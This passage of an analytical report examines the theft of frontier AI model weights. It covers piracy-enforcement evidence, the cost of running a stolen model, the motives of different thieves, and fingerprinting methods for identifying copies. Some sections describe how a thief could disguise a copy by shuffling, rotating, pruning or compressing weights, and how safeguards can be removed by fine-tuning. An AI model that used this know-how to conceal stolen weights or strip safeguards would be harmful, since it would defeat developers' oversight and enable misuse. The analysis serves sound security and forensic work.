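The three British blocks make a better comparison because the country and the method were the same each time. In 2012, courts ordered six internet providers, which together served 98% of the market, to block The Pirate Bay. The site had about 3.7 million British users. The providers blocked another 19 video sites in November 2013 and 53 more a year later, but the orders did not remove any films from the internet.

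The blocks applied to nearly everyone in the country, so Danaher and colleagues had no unaffected group of British users for comparison. Instead, they used individuals' web browsing records to compare people who had often visited the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never visited them. If the blocks worked, the frequent visitors should have changed their behaviour most.

After The Pirate Bay was blocked in 2012, its frequent users moved to other pirate sites or got around the block with a VPN, a service that passes traffic through its own computers. They did not use legal services more than before. After the blocks of 2013 and 2014, piracy fell overall, and frequent users of the blocked sites watched more on paid streaming services. The 2014 block also brought these services new subscribers.

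Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to search costs, the time and trouble of finding another site, learning to use it and checking it for harmful software. Suppose a user knows four of the 60 most popular pirate sites, chosen at random. If providers block one site, he still knows at least three that work. If they block 53, there is a 60% chance that he knows none that work, and a paid service may then be less trouble than a new search. The researchers considered whether a larger block might convince people that the authorities had become stricter, but their evidence pointed to search costs.

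#### A single closure that did raise legal use

The Brazilian study suggests that an owner may not always need to act against many sites at once. Brazilian police raided a single site, MegaFilmesHD, on 18 November 2015. Like Kino.to, it stored no films, but it had about 60 million visits a month and roughly 150,000 links, nearly all to films in Portuguese or with Portuguese subtitles or dubbing.

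Danaher and colleagues followed 2,557 Brazilian internet users for three months before the raid and three months after it. Visits to other pirate sites of the same kind rose by about 70%, and time spent on Netflix rose by about 40%. But Netflix was already growing in Brazil, and 60% of the sample had never used MegaFilmesHD, so the researchers compared heavy users of the site with light users and non-users. They estimated that the closure increased visits to other pirate sites by 20%, visits to Netflix by 6%, and time on Netflix by 11%.

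Many users therefore found another pirate site, but some decided to pay. Students and unemployed people were the least likely to turn to Netflix. The result fits the search-cost explanation if MegaFilmesHD was much more convenient for Brazilians than its rivals. In that case, the effect of enforcement depends on how much harder piracy becomes for an ordinary user, which the number of blocked sites indicates only roughly.

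#### Who paid for the research

Michael Smith and Rahul Telang, who wrote or co-wrote much of this research, work at Carnegie Mellon University. Smith and two colleagues carried out the Brazilian study under the university's Initiative for Digital Entertainment Analytics, which receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association, the trade body of the large film studios. They disclose the gifts in the study, describe them as unrestricted, and state that "all findings and errors are entirely our own."

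The disclosure doesn't rule out bias, because researchers can be independent in each study and still choose questions that suit a sponsor. Members of this group produced the sales figures for France, the 6.5–8.5% for Megaupload and all the estimates for Britain and Brazil in the table. They also published the finding that the British block of 2012 failed, which didn't help the film industry. Researchers outside the group have reported gains too. Imke Reimers, for example, found that e-book sales rose when a private company had pirated copies removed from the web. But the studies that found no benefit from closing Kino.to or from a Dutch block of The Pirate Bay also came from outside the group. The claim that blocking many sites works better than blocking one would be stronger if economists without industry funding had confirmed it.

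### Pressure on internet providers

Only internet providers can match an IP address to a customer, and they can also cut the customer off, so copyright owners in the United States send them notices and expect them to act. Engadget's *Supreme Court rules ISPs aren't liable for subscribers' music piracy* reports that a monitoring firm sent 163,148 notices over roughly two years to Cox, a provider with about six million subscribers. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for copyright infringement, about one for every 5,100 notices.

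Sony and other music companies sued Cox in 2018, arguing that it had knowingly kept serving customers who repeatedly infringed copyright. A jury awarded them $1 billion, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the verdict on 25 March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a company is now liable for its users' infringement under this doctrine only if it intended the infringement. An owner can show intent by proving that the company encouraged people to infringe or offered a service designed for infringement. Knowing that some customers will use an ordinary internet connection to copy music is not enough.

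The decision also weakens companies' incentive to comply with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The act protects online companies from certain copyright claims if they remove infringing material when an owner notifies them and close the accounts of repeat infringers. The Court pointed out that the act gives companies a defence but does not itself make them liable. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the breadth of the ruling. She warned that internet providers "no longer face any realistic probability of secondary liability" and so have little reason to meet the act's conditions.

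The music companies have since dropped similar cases against other providers. Van der Sar reports in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit* that RCN, a provider they sued in 2019, has asked a New Jersey court to dismiss what it calls the major labels' last such case. Owners can still sue the people who copy, and American companies may keep removing files voluntarily. But the Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to sue other companies whose services some users misuse, including AI companies and online marketplaces. An owner of stolen weights who asks an American company to take down a copy may therefore have to rely more on the company's goodwill than a film studio did before 2026. Congress could change this by writing a broader rule into the Copyright Act.

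### Fewer pirates does not mean more pirates caught

The measures against pirate sites with the best record are those that make piracy inconvenient for large numbers of ordinary users. They work because a legal service offers these users what they want at a modest price, and many will pay to avoid a tedious search. With stolen weights, the same approach could hinder only people looking for a leaked copy or a cheap service that runs on one, and only if the owner could remove or block most of the places that offer them.

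Nearly all of these studies measure sales or use, and none measures the share of copiers whom the authorities caught. A country could reduce piracy by 10% without identifying anyone, since measures like Britain's blocks do not require it. It could also identify millions of people and hardly change their behaviour.

France came closer to the second case. Hadopi obtained a customer's name for each of its 2.4 million first warnings, so it often succeeded at the links that look hardest for stolen weights. It usually stopped short of a penalty because the law gave people two more chances and few reached the third stage. The Cox figures are similar, with many notices and very few disconnections. The low rate of punishment for public file-sharing is therefore weak evidence that copiers are hard to find. For private copying, there is no evidence either way, since investigators can't calculate what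 share they catch without knowing how many copies exist.

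## What a thief must do to benefit from stolen weights

Someone who copies a friend's music can play it on his own phone without anyone else knowing, but a stolen frontier model won't run on a phone. The thief needs accelerators, which are chips that do huge numbers of multiplications at once, electricity, and people who can make the model work. If he has to get any of these from outsiders, one of them might notice him, even if he never shares the model.

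### The cost of running a trillion weights

The developers of closed frontier models don't publish what it takes to run them. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is a reasonable substitute because it has about a trillion weights. To answer at a useful speed, the accelerators have to hold all the weights in their own memory, so the size of the file largely determines how many chips the model needs. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from a Bulgarian supercomputing centre, describes a version that uses roughly four bits per weight instead of 16, which cuts the file from about 2 terabytes to 594 gigabytes. (Compression also makes a theft quicker, as Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*.)

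The four-bit version needs about 640 gigabytes of memory, including some room for the text the model is working on. An H200, a widely rented Nvidia chip, has 141 gigabytes, so five would hold the model, but servers usually contain eight. vLLM is free software for running language models, and its guide, *Kimi K2.6*, lists eight H200s or four of the newer B300s. Nvidia's *Kimi-K2.6* describes a tested set-up with four B200s. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct* lists 16 chips for an earlier Moonshot model of the same size at eight bits per weight.

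The table multiplies these numbers by the median on-demand prices for November 2026 that Sarı (2026) collected for the *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*.

| Bits per weight | Chips | Price per chip-hour | Cost per hour | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 H200 | $4.61 | $37 | $323,000 |
| 4 | 4 B200 | $7.99 | $32 | $280,000 |
| 4 | 4 B300 | $9.32 | $37 | $327,000 |
| 8 | 16 H200 | $4.61 | $74 | $646,000 |

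Actual bills vary by provider, from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour for an H200, and customers who commit to a longer period pay less. But even the highest figure in the table is tiny compared with the cost of training. A year's rent for eight H200s is about 1/1,500 of the $490 million that Grok 4 cost to train. If the stolen model had five times as many weights, the rent would still be about $1.6 million.

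One such server could be enough for a research team. Nvidia tuned its set-up to produce roughly 50 word fragments a second for each user, which is faster than most people read. A public service that needed 1,000 servers with eight H200s each would pay $323 million a year in rent, and the servers would draw about 10 megawatts of power.

A thief might also struggle to find that many chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that almost none were available to rent early in the year. In early November, Sarı could confirm availability for only 15% of B200 listings and 10% of B300 listings, though the stock status of many others was unknown. The market seems to have eased more recently. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports a sudden excess of supply. A shortage matters much more to a thief who wants 8,000 chips than to one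 who wants eight.

The cost of skilled staff is harder to estimate. Kimi K2.6 comes with published instructions, whereas a stolen closed model may depend on the developer's own software. In the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant guesses that getting a model to run from the weights alone could take anything from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how unusual its design is. That range is too wide to be of much use. The participant also considers having only the weights unrealistic, because a thief who can reach them can probably also reach important parts of the code.

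### How quickly a copy loses value

To a thief who wants a useful model, a stolen copy is worth only as much as its advantage over the best open-weight model, which anyone can download for free. The stolen model doesn't deteriorate, but its advantage shrinks as open-weight models improve. By contrast, a song from 1975 is as good as it ever was, however many songs musicians have recorded since.

A copy stolen on the day of a model's release would keep that advantage for only roughly four to seven months. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on an index that combines many tests. It also finds that the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate open-weight models would need about seven months to gain 8 points.

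Other estimates from 2026 fall in the same range. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out the previous December. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records a lag of six to seven months in cyberattack and defence skills as of October.

Because the advantage is so brief, delays are expensive. Suppose a stolen copy is at first worth $1 million a month more than the best free model, and this advantage falls in a straight line to zero over six months. The advantage is worth $3 million in total. If the thief's engineers need two months to get the copy running, the thief loses about $1.7 million of that, far more than the rent for the chips.

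A model stolen before its release stays valuable for longer, because the thief also has it during the months when nobody else outside the developer can use it. The copy may also be worth more to a developer that is further behind. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

### Is it worth trying to keep weights secret?

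In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, Muffett argues that protecting frontier weights will become less important over time. He has worked with large computers since 1985 and has seen attempts to control Unix source code, cryptography and copied music fail. AT&T owned Unix, an operating system widely used in universities, and supplied its source code to researchers who needed it under severe legal restrictions. The researchers largely ignored the restrictions and shared copies for about twenty years, until Linux, a free alternative, became good enough to replace Unix for most purposes. Muffett thinks AI is following the same path, but faster. Less than two years after the first big leak of a company's model, people were running a model with 671 billion weights on $1,500 computers for fun. He thinks developers should publish their work and stay ahead by innovating.

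Muffett's examples are better evidence about what happens after a leak than about whether one will happen, because AT&T gave its code to universities, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps the file. His argument about Linux is stronger because it concerns the value of the secret. Once a free system did the same job as Unix, nobody had to catch the people who had copied Unix. Open-weight models similarly make stolen weights less valuable, but they have not caught up with the frontier. Epoch AI put their average lag at about three months in October 2025 and at four months in May 2026.

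Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, accepts much of the pessimists' case. Attackers need to succeed only once, and states can spend enormous sums. Stuxnet, the sabotage of an Iranian nuclear plant, reportedly cost about a billion dollars. Strict security also slows research, which is hard for companies to accept when they are only a few months ahead of their rivals. Brundage would therefore not try to protect most algorithmic secrets, which an employee can carry in his head. He considers weights a better target for protection because the files are large and almost nobody needs direct access to them, even inside the company. He would aim to make stealing the most important weights cost much more than recreating them, while leaving many other models open.

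Brundage and Muffett disagree mainly about whether a lead of a few months is worth protecting, and commercially it may not be. But Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on securing weights, is more worried about misuse. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, he points out that a thief escapes the developer's monitoring and can remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further). He concludes that there is "almost nothing to stop" someone with the weights from abusing the model. A thief still needs computing power, the architecture and technical skill, but Nevo calls these "fairly small potatoes" compared with what it takes to produce the weights.

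Nevo said that whether a stolen copy loses its value when better models appear depends on its use. The loss matters in economic competition, though he thought a theft could still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If a model can help someone do something terrible, he doesn't care that its developer has a better one a few months later. This seems right, but open-weight models may acquire the same dangerous abilities within months, so keeping the weights secret would mostly delay the spread of those abilities. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats this delay as time for defenders to prepare for attackers who have similar abilities without the same safeguards, and a theft would take that time away.

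### What five kinds of thief would gain and reveal

An ideological leaker wants everyone to have the weights, so he succeeds as soon as other people download them. He needs no accelerators, and it hardly matters to him that the copy will soon be out of date. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee mentions activists who believe all models should be open, but thinks they are very unlikely to succeed in such a theft. A public leak gives outsiders the most to examine, since the developer can download the file and inspect every weight. But the leaker never has to use the file again, so investigators can learn about him only from the theft and the upload.

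#### Selling access

A thief who sells answers from a stolen model has to attract customers, so the developer's staff can pose as customers and ask the model test questions. Banerjee also doubts that such a service could make money, because even a state like Russia has too few accelerators to compete with OpenAI on price, and the developer could respond by releasing a better model. The exception would be a stolen model that its developer hasn't released yet and that performs unusually well for its price.

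The thief could sell the file instead. Banerjee suggests that a government might pay $100 million or more, but doubts that weights are worth that much when open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. A single sale reveals far less than a public service because only the buyer and the go-betweens know about it, although any of them could become an informant.

#### A competitor's product

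A competing developer could rename the stolen model and sell it as its own. It would save the cost of training and might catch up by several months. It already has chips, engineers and paying customers, so it would avoid most of the difficulties that make Banerjee sceptical about a thief running a public service.

The weights would teach a thief little about building the next model, though Banerjee makes an exception for models trained on their developer's internal documents. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) qualifies this slightly, noting that weights can also reveal some of the methods used to create them.

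The original developer could query the competitor's product like any other customer. The competitor's own engineers are also a risk, because many of them would normally know about a large training run and might wonder why there hadn't been one. Fine-tuning the model first may make the resemblance less obvious, but the company would still have to explain to its staff where the model came from.

#### Private use inside a company

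A bank or a drug company might run a stolen model only for its own employees. If the developer already sells answers from the same model, the company gains little more than what it would have paid for them. If it would have paid $2 million a year, and running a copy takes two rented servers at a total of about $646,000 and three engineers at $300,000 each, the company saves roughly $450,000. By Becker's reasoning, a penalty of about $23 million would deter it even if the chance of conviction were only 2%. The penalty calculated earlier, for a thief who values the weights at Grok 4's training cost, was $24.5 billion.

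The gain would be larger if the developer refused to serve the company or had not yet released the model. Outsiders would see almost nothing in either case. Some employees would have to know where the model came from, but fewer than when a company uses unlicensed software, because most could use what looked like an ordinary internal chatbot.

#### A state intelligence service

A state has the most to gain from a model that its developer hasn't released. Banerjee imagines a future model that speeds up AI research fivefold. A country that was behind could use a stolen copy to speed up its own research, and wouldn't need to sell anything. An intelligence service might also use a model without safeguards for surveillance or weapons development.

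Banerjee expects states to keep such a copy secret. If a state published the weights or offered the model to the public, the developer could easily recognise it, for example by typing a secret phrase it had trained the model to respond to. The state would then face diplomatic consequences for the theft. This account of the incentives is plausible, but Banerjee describes the post as hastily written and gives no cases. Banerjee also assumes that other governments would accept the developer's evidence and that the thief cares what they think.

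Nevo's account of the SolarWinds operation shows how long a state can use stolen information without being detected. Starting in 2019, a group linked to Russian foreign intelligence installed malicious software in more than 200 organisations, including the Pentagon, and had undetected access for about 14 months. A security company then noticed suspicious activity in its clients' networks, and investigators who now knew what to look for found the same signs in many other places. The discovery came from traces of the break-in. Outsiders still don't fully know what the group took, let alone what Russia did with it.

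### Could computing use reveal a hidden copy?

A thief can't run a frontier model at scale without accelerators, which are expensive physical objects that a few companies make. Brundage calls computing hardware "relatively governable" compared with ideas, but also points out that most of it runs models rather than training them. The use of accelerators may therefore not reveal the thief, because a data centre that runs a stolen model is doing the same kind of work as most other AI data centres.

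A cloud provider's bill normally shows who rented the chips, how many and for how long. Eight H200s rented for a year could be running stolen weights or Kimi K2.6, which anyone may download. To tell which, the provider would need a record of the weights the customer loaded and something to compare them with. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that customers who share a cloud server can sometimes see how much processing each other's applications use. Such measurements might suggest a model's size, but a legal model of the same size could produce similar ones.

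Even a fairly accurate test of usage records would mostly flag innocent customers. Suppose 10,000 cloud customers run models of about a trillion weights, and one of them is a thief. Suppose also that the test has a 90% chance of flagging the thief and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag about 500 innocent customers, so a given flagged customer would have about a 1 in 560 chance of being the thief. Investigators could use the list to decide where to look next, but they could hardly accuse anyone based on it.

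Records of customers' identities could shorten the list. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that Nvidia's overseas cloud partners face a 51% non-Chinese quota. To comply, a provider has to know where its customers come from. That would help if investigators already suspected someone from a particular country, though a front company might hide the customer's origin. Cloud records also wouldn't help with a thief who owns his chips. Downing puts the black-market price of a rack of B300s at $2.8 million, which a state or a large company could easily afford.

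Computing records might be more revealing if they showed that a company had never used enough chips to train the model it was selling. The absence of a large training run would be suspicious for a developer that suddenly reached the frontier, though efficient training could also explain it. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train, and that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released six months later, took 5.8 × 10²⁴, about one 86th as many. The two models have almost the same score on Epoch AI's index. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but the difference would be large even if that estimate were several times too high. Distillation can also reduce the computation needed for training.

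Monitoring computing use is therefore a poor way to discover a small hidden deployment, and the thieves with the most to gain from secrecy could keep theirs small or run a large one in their own data centres. Usage records become more useful once investigators have a suspect. A cloud provider could then tell them when the suspect began renting enough memory for a model of the right size, who paid, and perhaps whether a file of several hundred gigabytes arrived shortly after the theft. Investigators would still have to show that the model running on the rented chips came from the stolen weights.

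## Recognising a copy from its weights

Investigators who obtain the file a suspect is running, perhaps because he published it, still have to show that it derives from the stolen model. Computers usually compare files by their hashes, short codes calculated from a file's entire contents. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. But *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) points out that hashes can't trace models, because changing any weight changes the hash. A thief who compressed a model to four bits per weight to save on chips would change nearly all its weights.

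A recompressed film also has a new hash, but anyone can recognise it by watching it. Investigators can't recognise a model by looking at a trillion numbers, so they need a fingerprint, a feature that a model's copies share and other models lack. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes natural fingerprints, which training leaves in every model, from fingerprints that a developer inserts on purpose. Investigators can use a natural fingerprint even if the developer did not prepare before the theft.

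### Changes that leave the answers the same

The simplest fingerprint is the weights themselves. Fine-tuning moves most weights only slightly, so a weight-by-weight comparison will show that a fine-tuned copy is very similar to the original. The comparison fails if someone rearranges the model's weights.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron calculates a number and passes it on. Suppose neuron A calculates 3x, neuron B calculates 5x, and the next layer adds twice A to B, which makes 11x. If someone swaps the two neurons and also swaps the weights 2 and 1 in the next layer, the result is still 11x, but all four weights differ from the originals when compared position by position. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled neurons in fine-tuned versions of four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the ordinary similarity score lost more than 93% of its signal.

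The weights that control attention allow a further disguise. Attention determines how much each word fragment affects the processing of the others. It uses two tables of weights, the query matrix and the key matrix. In the standard design, only their product affects the answers. To calculate each entry of the product, one multiplies a row of the query matrix by a row of the key matrix, number by number, and adds up the results. In the table below, the first entry of the original product is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5.

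| | Query matrix (rows) | Key matrix (rows) | Product (rows) | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2), (0, 2) | (3, 1), (0, 1) | (5, 2), (2, 2) | 6 and 1 |
| Both matrices rotated by 90° | (−2, 1), (−2, 0) | (−1, 3), (−1, 0) | (5, 2), (2, 2) | 6 and 1 |
| Rows then swapped | (−2, 0), (−2, 1) | (−1, 0), (−1, 3) | (2, 2), (2, 5) | 6 and 1 |

One can picture each row of a matrix as an arrow. The product depends only on the lengths of the arrows and the angles between them, so turning them all by 90° changes all eight weights but not the product. Swapping the rows moves the numbers in the product around but doesn't change its singular values, which measure how far a matrix stretches space in its main directions. The original product stretches the arrow (2, 1) to six times its length and leaves the length of (1, −2) unchanged, so its singular values are 6 and 1.

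### Fingerprints calculated from the weights

*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) turns this into a practical test. For each of a model's first eight layers, it takes the 256 largest singular values of the query-key product and 256 similar quantities, called eigenvalues, from a related product. These 4,096 numbers form the fingerprint, whatever the model's size. The distance between two models is the sum of the differences between their fingerprints, and a distance below 24 counts as a match.

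Fine-tuning adds a matrix to the product, but each singular value can move by at most the largest factor by which that matrix multiplies an arrow's length. If that factor is 0.1, the 6 and the 1 in the example can each move by at most 0.1.

HuRef, a method from 2023, has two versions. HuRef-PCS compares all the weights by position, so shuffling defeats it. HuRef-ICS compares products of weight matrices that stay the same under shuffling and rotation.

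Other methods summarise the weights more coarsely. Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, measure how steeply the values of each weight matrix fall from the largest to the smallest. Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant or reordering its neurons doesn't affect this measure. They assembled up to 499 models and found that the pattern forms mostly during the original training and barely changes afterwards.

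*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compares models by how the overall size of the weights in each layer rises and falls from the first layer to the last. In tests on over 110 pairs of models, copies from a common base scored highest. Models of different sizes from the same series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, share a training recipe but not a set of weights, and they also scored higher than unrelated models. An engineer who reused a former employer's recipe at a new company might therefore produce a model with a suspicious score without having taken the weights.

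### Comparing how models process the same text

A second family of tests runs both models on the same texts and compares their internal activity. REEF, a method from 2024, typically uses 200 texts and records the activity in one layer. Neuron 5 in one model need not correspond to neuron 5 in another, so REEF compares the activity that different texts produce within each model. If texts 12 and 80 produce almost identical activity in one model but text 33 produces very different activity, REEF checks whether the same is true in the other. The similarity score runs from 0 to 1, and REEF treats models that score below 0.5 as unrelated.

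*ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 60 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". It records how changing the word shifts a model's attention, then uses the same kind of score as REEF to compare these shifts between models.

*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from brain research. It identifies groups of neurons that become active together, and tests whether the activity of a group in one model rises and falls with that of a group in the other. The method is designed for copies with added layers or neurons. Like Chen and colleagues' measure, it finds a strong resemblance between models of different sizes from the same series.

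### A test with a known error rate

A score of 0.9 or a distance of 12 is hard to interpret without knowing how often unrelated models reach it. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that measures this directly. A model's weights start out random, so chance determines which function each neuron ends up with. If two developers train the same design separately, neuron 5 in one model is no more likely to resemble neuron 5 in the other than to resemble neuron 6,000. But in a fine-tuned copy, neuron 5 still resembles neuron 5 in the original.

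The owner can shuffle the neurons of its own model 99 times and measure how similar the original and each shuffled version are to the suspect model. If the two models are independent, all 100 orderings are equally likely to be the most similar, so the original has a 1% chance. If the original is the most similar, the p-value is 0.01, meaning that unrelated models would produce a result at least this striking 1% of the time.

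A faster version pairs each neuron in one model with the most similar neuron in the other, then checks whether the matched neurons appear in the same order. Zhu and colleagues applied it to all 210 pairs of 21 models with 7 billion weights each. The test identified all 69 pairs of related models, with p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to store.

If an owner accuses a developer of copying only when the p-value is below one in a million, the false positive rate, which is the share of unrelated models that the test flags as copies, is at most one in a million. This limit holds whatever data the two developers used. It requires only that the owner trained its own model in the ordinary way, and the owner knows whether it did.

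Most other methods have to estimate their false positive rate from examples. Thakur and Khoury, for instance, compare a suspect's score with the scores of independently trained models of the same design. They had seven such models for Llama 2, a widely copied open-weight model from Meta. A suspect that scores higher than all seven is clearly unusual, but the comparison formally guarantees only a p-value of one in eight.

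The exact test fails if the suspect has shuffled the model's neurons, so Zhu and colleagues also developed a more robust version. In many models each neuron has two sets of incoming weights, and moving a neuron means moving both. The robust test pairs up the two models' neurons twice, once using each set, and checks whether the pairings agree. This version has no mathematical guarantee, but on the 141 unrelated pairs its results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as genuine p-values would be.

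Zhu and colleagues then tried to produce a false match by training two 7-billion-weight models on the same data from different random starts. They tested the models at four points in training, and the results ranged from 0.027 to 0.809. A court that treated any result below 0.05 as proof of copying would have wrongly found a copy. One such result in four tries is not surprising, and 0.027 is far from the values for real copies.

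### How well the tests cope with ordinary changes

The table compares four methods on models derived from the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2. Higher HuRef, REEF and AttnDiff scores indicate a closer match, as does a smaller SELF distance. Where two HuRef figures appear, the first comes from the SELF study and the second from the AttnDiff study.

| Change to Llama 2 | SELF (match below 24) | HuRef-ICS | REEF | AttnDiff |
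|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 370 million word fragments | 0.9 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuning on 13 billion | 1.2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Further training on 500 billion (Code Llama) | 12.7 | 0.26 / 0.51 | 0.995 | 0.989 |
| Further training on 700 billion (Llemma) | 12.7 | 0.23 / 0.51 | 0.996 | 0.986 |
| Pruning to 2.7 billion weights, then retraining | 9.8 | 0.46 | 0.970 | – |
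| Pruning to 1.3 billion weights, no retraining | 23.3 | 0.49 | 0.937 | – |

Ordinary fine-tuning barely hides a model's origin, but long further training makes some tests less reliable. Llemma's extra training amounted to more than a third of what Llama 2 had originally received, and the lower of its two HuRef scores is below the 0.25 that the AttnDiff study reports for a model with unrelated weights. Thakur and Khoury's score also fell, from 0.995 for the chat version of Llama 2 to 0.336 for Code Llama, but the seven unrelated models they tested all scored below 0.001. Zhu and colleagues' test still gave a p-value too small to measure for Llemma.

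Pruning removes weights or whole neurons to make a model smaller. SELF only just recognised the most heavily pruned model in the table, with a score of 23.3 against a threshold of 24. Meta used layers of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 to make a 3-billion-weight version. The robust independence test can compare individual layers, and it identified which ones Meta had used.

Compression does even less to hide a copy. SELF measured distances of less than 0.02 between two models and their four-bit versions, so compressing a stolen model to fit it on one server would not disguise it.

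#### Merged models and added layers

Merging mixes the weights of several models, usually ones that developers fine-tuned from a common base. SELF, HuRef, REEF and AttnDiff all recognised the three parents of a Japanese model. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) also recovers the proportions in which the parents were mixed. Each merged weight is roughly a weighted average of the parents' weights, and the same proportions apply to millions of weights, so a standard statistical fit can find them. For one model with a published recipe of 36%, 34% and 30%, the fit gave 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. But SELF, HuRef and REEF all missed a model that contained only a little of its parent.

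Added layers cause more trouble, because many tests compare each layer only with the layer at the same position in the other model. Neither HuRef nor Thakur and Khoury's method can compare models with different numbers of layers. The modelDNA tool found no match for SOLAR, whose developers had extended an existing model from 32 layers to 48, though it did report the difference in layer count. Comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other avoids the problem. Zhu and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 and its smaller version, which have 32 and 28 layers. By testing individual sets of weights, they also found parts of Mistral 7B in StripedHyena, a model with a partly different architecture.

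#### Error rates and model sizes

In the largest direct comparison, the SELF team used a collection of 65 models from seven families, with 1.1 to 14 billion weights:

| Method | Correct decisions | Copies recognised at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| SELF | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| HuRef-ICS | 98.3% | 88.8% |
| REEF | 89.4% | 62.7% |

SELF's developers chose the threshold of 24 partly because it gave the best result on this collection, so the figure for correct decisions is slightly inflated.

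Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on public models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share nearly three million models. It identified the right parent for all 13 suspects in the main test and wrongly flagged none of 107 unrelated pairs. Even so, a sample of that size can't rule out a false positive rate of nearly 3%. At that rate, a search of the whole site for one stolen model would flag about 80,000 unrelated models. But modelDNA takes about two minutes per model and reads only 1–2% of a typical file, so a website could use it to screen uploads, much as YouTube does with Content ID, and run a stricter test on whatever it flags.

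None of these tests has been run on a frontier-scale model. The largest model in the results described here is Miqu, a leaked model with 70 billion weights from the French developer Mistral. Zhu and colleagues showed that it derives from the Llama 2 model of the same size. A model with a trillion weights is about 14 times larger. Many of Thakur and Khoury's results come from language models with only 30 million weights or even smaller networks.

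A model's size alone probably won't make the tests fail. More neurons give the independence tests more evidence, and SELF uses only eight layers. A lack of comparison models could be a bigger problem for methods that estimate their error rates from examples, since few developers outside the owner's company will have trained a model of the same size and design. The exact independence test avoids this problem because it generates its own comparisons by shuffling.

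### Unrelated models that look alike

REEF has some of the best scores in the table of Llama 2 copies, but it also gives high scores to models that are not copies. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied REEF to 14 models, two from each of seven families. All 84 unrelated pairs scored above 0.5, with an average of 0.718. Related pairs averaged 0.843, and the two ranges overlapped.

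Part of the cause is a flaw in the formula. With only 200 texts and thousands of neurons, it gives high similarity scores even to random numbers. Two unrelated sets of random numbers scored 0.976, which a corrected formula reduced to 0.001. The correction helped much less with real models, and unrelated pairs still averaged 0.646. One Qwen model scored as more similar to an unrelated model than to its own fine-tuned version.

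Tang and colleagues then compared untrained models of the same designs. These averaged a similarity of 0.46 across the layers, compared with 0.69 for the trained models. Training on similar text therefore seems to make models process language in similar ways, whoever builds them.

In the SELF study, Zhang and colleagues also found false positives, but only with some texts. REEF scores between Llama 2 and seven unrelated models were 0.19–0.24 on one set of questions and 0.59–0.68 on a set of sentences from film reviews. Tang and colleagues got their high scores on that same set of questions, so the choice of models or some detail of the method must matter too. Both teams were promoting their own methods and had an interest in finding faults in REEF.

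AttnDiff may have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues report that unrelated families score below 0.22. They also tested a model built on Llama 2 and trained to imitate two others. It scored 0.996 with Llama 2 and 0.795 with OpenLLaMA, an independently trained model. AttnDiff's score is the cosine of an angle, so the tested model is about 5° from Llama 2 and 37° from OpenLLaMA. If all the scores used the same sentences, Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA are at most 42° apart and must score at least 0.74 with each other, despite being independent.

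A dishonest accuser could also choose the texts to suit his case. HuRef-ICS needs an input text as well, and the SELF team searched for one that would make two unrelated models look related. After 100 rounds, the similarity rose from 28% to 95%, without any change to either model. A court that relied on such a test would have to let someone other than the accuser choose the texts. Neither SELF nor Thakur and Khoury's method uses any texts.

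### Deliberate disguise

Shuffling and rotation defeat plain comparisons of weights but not the better methods. When the SELF team applied them to a model with 1.3 billion weights, the distance from the original stayed below 0.03. Thakur and Khoury's score changed by less than one part in ten million after shuffling. Comparisons of activity are largely unaffected because they don't depend on neuron order. The robust independence test still worked after Zhu and colleagues replaced individual parts of a model with newly trained ones. Zhu and colleagues also found other changes that defeat HuRef but not this test.

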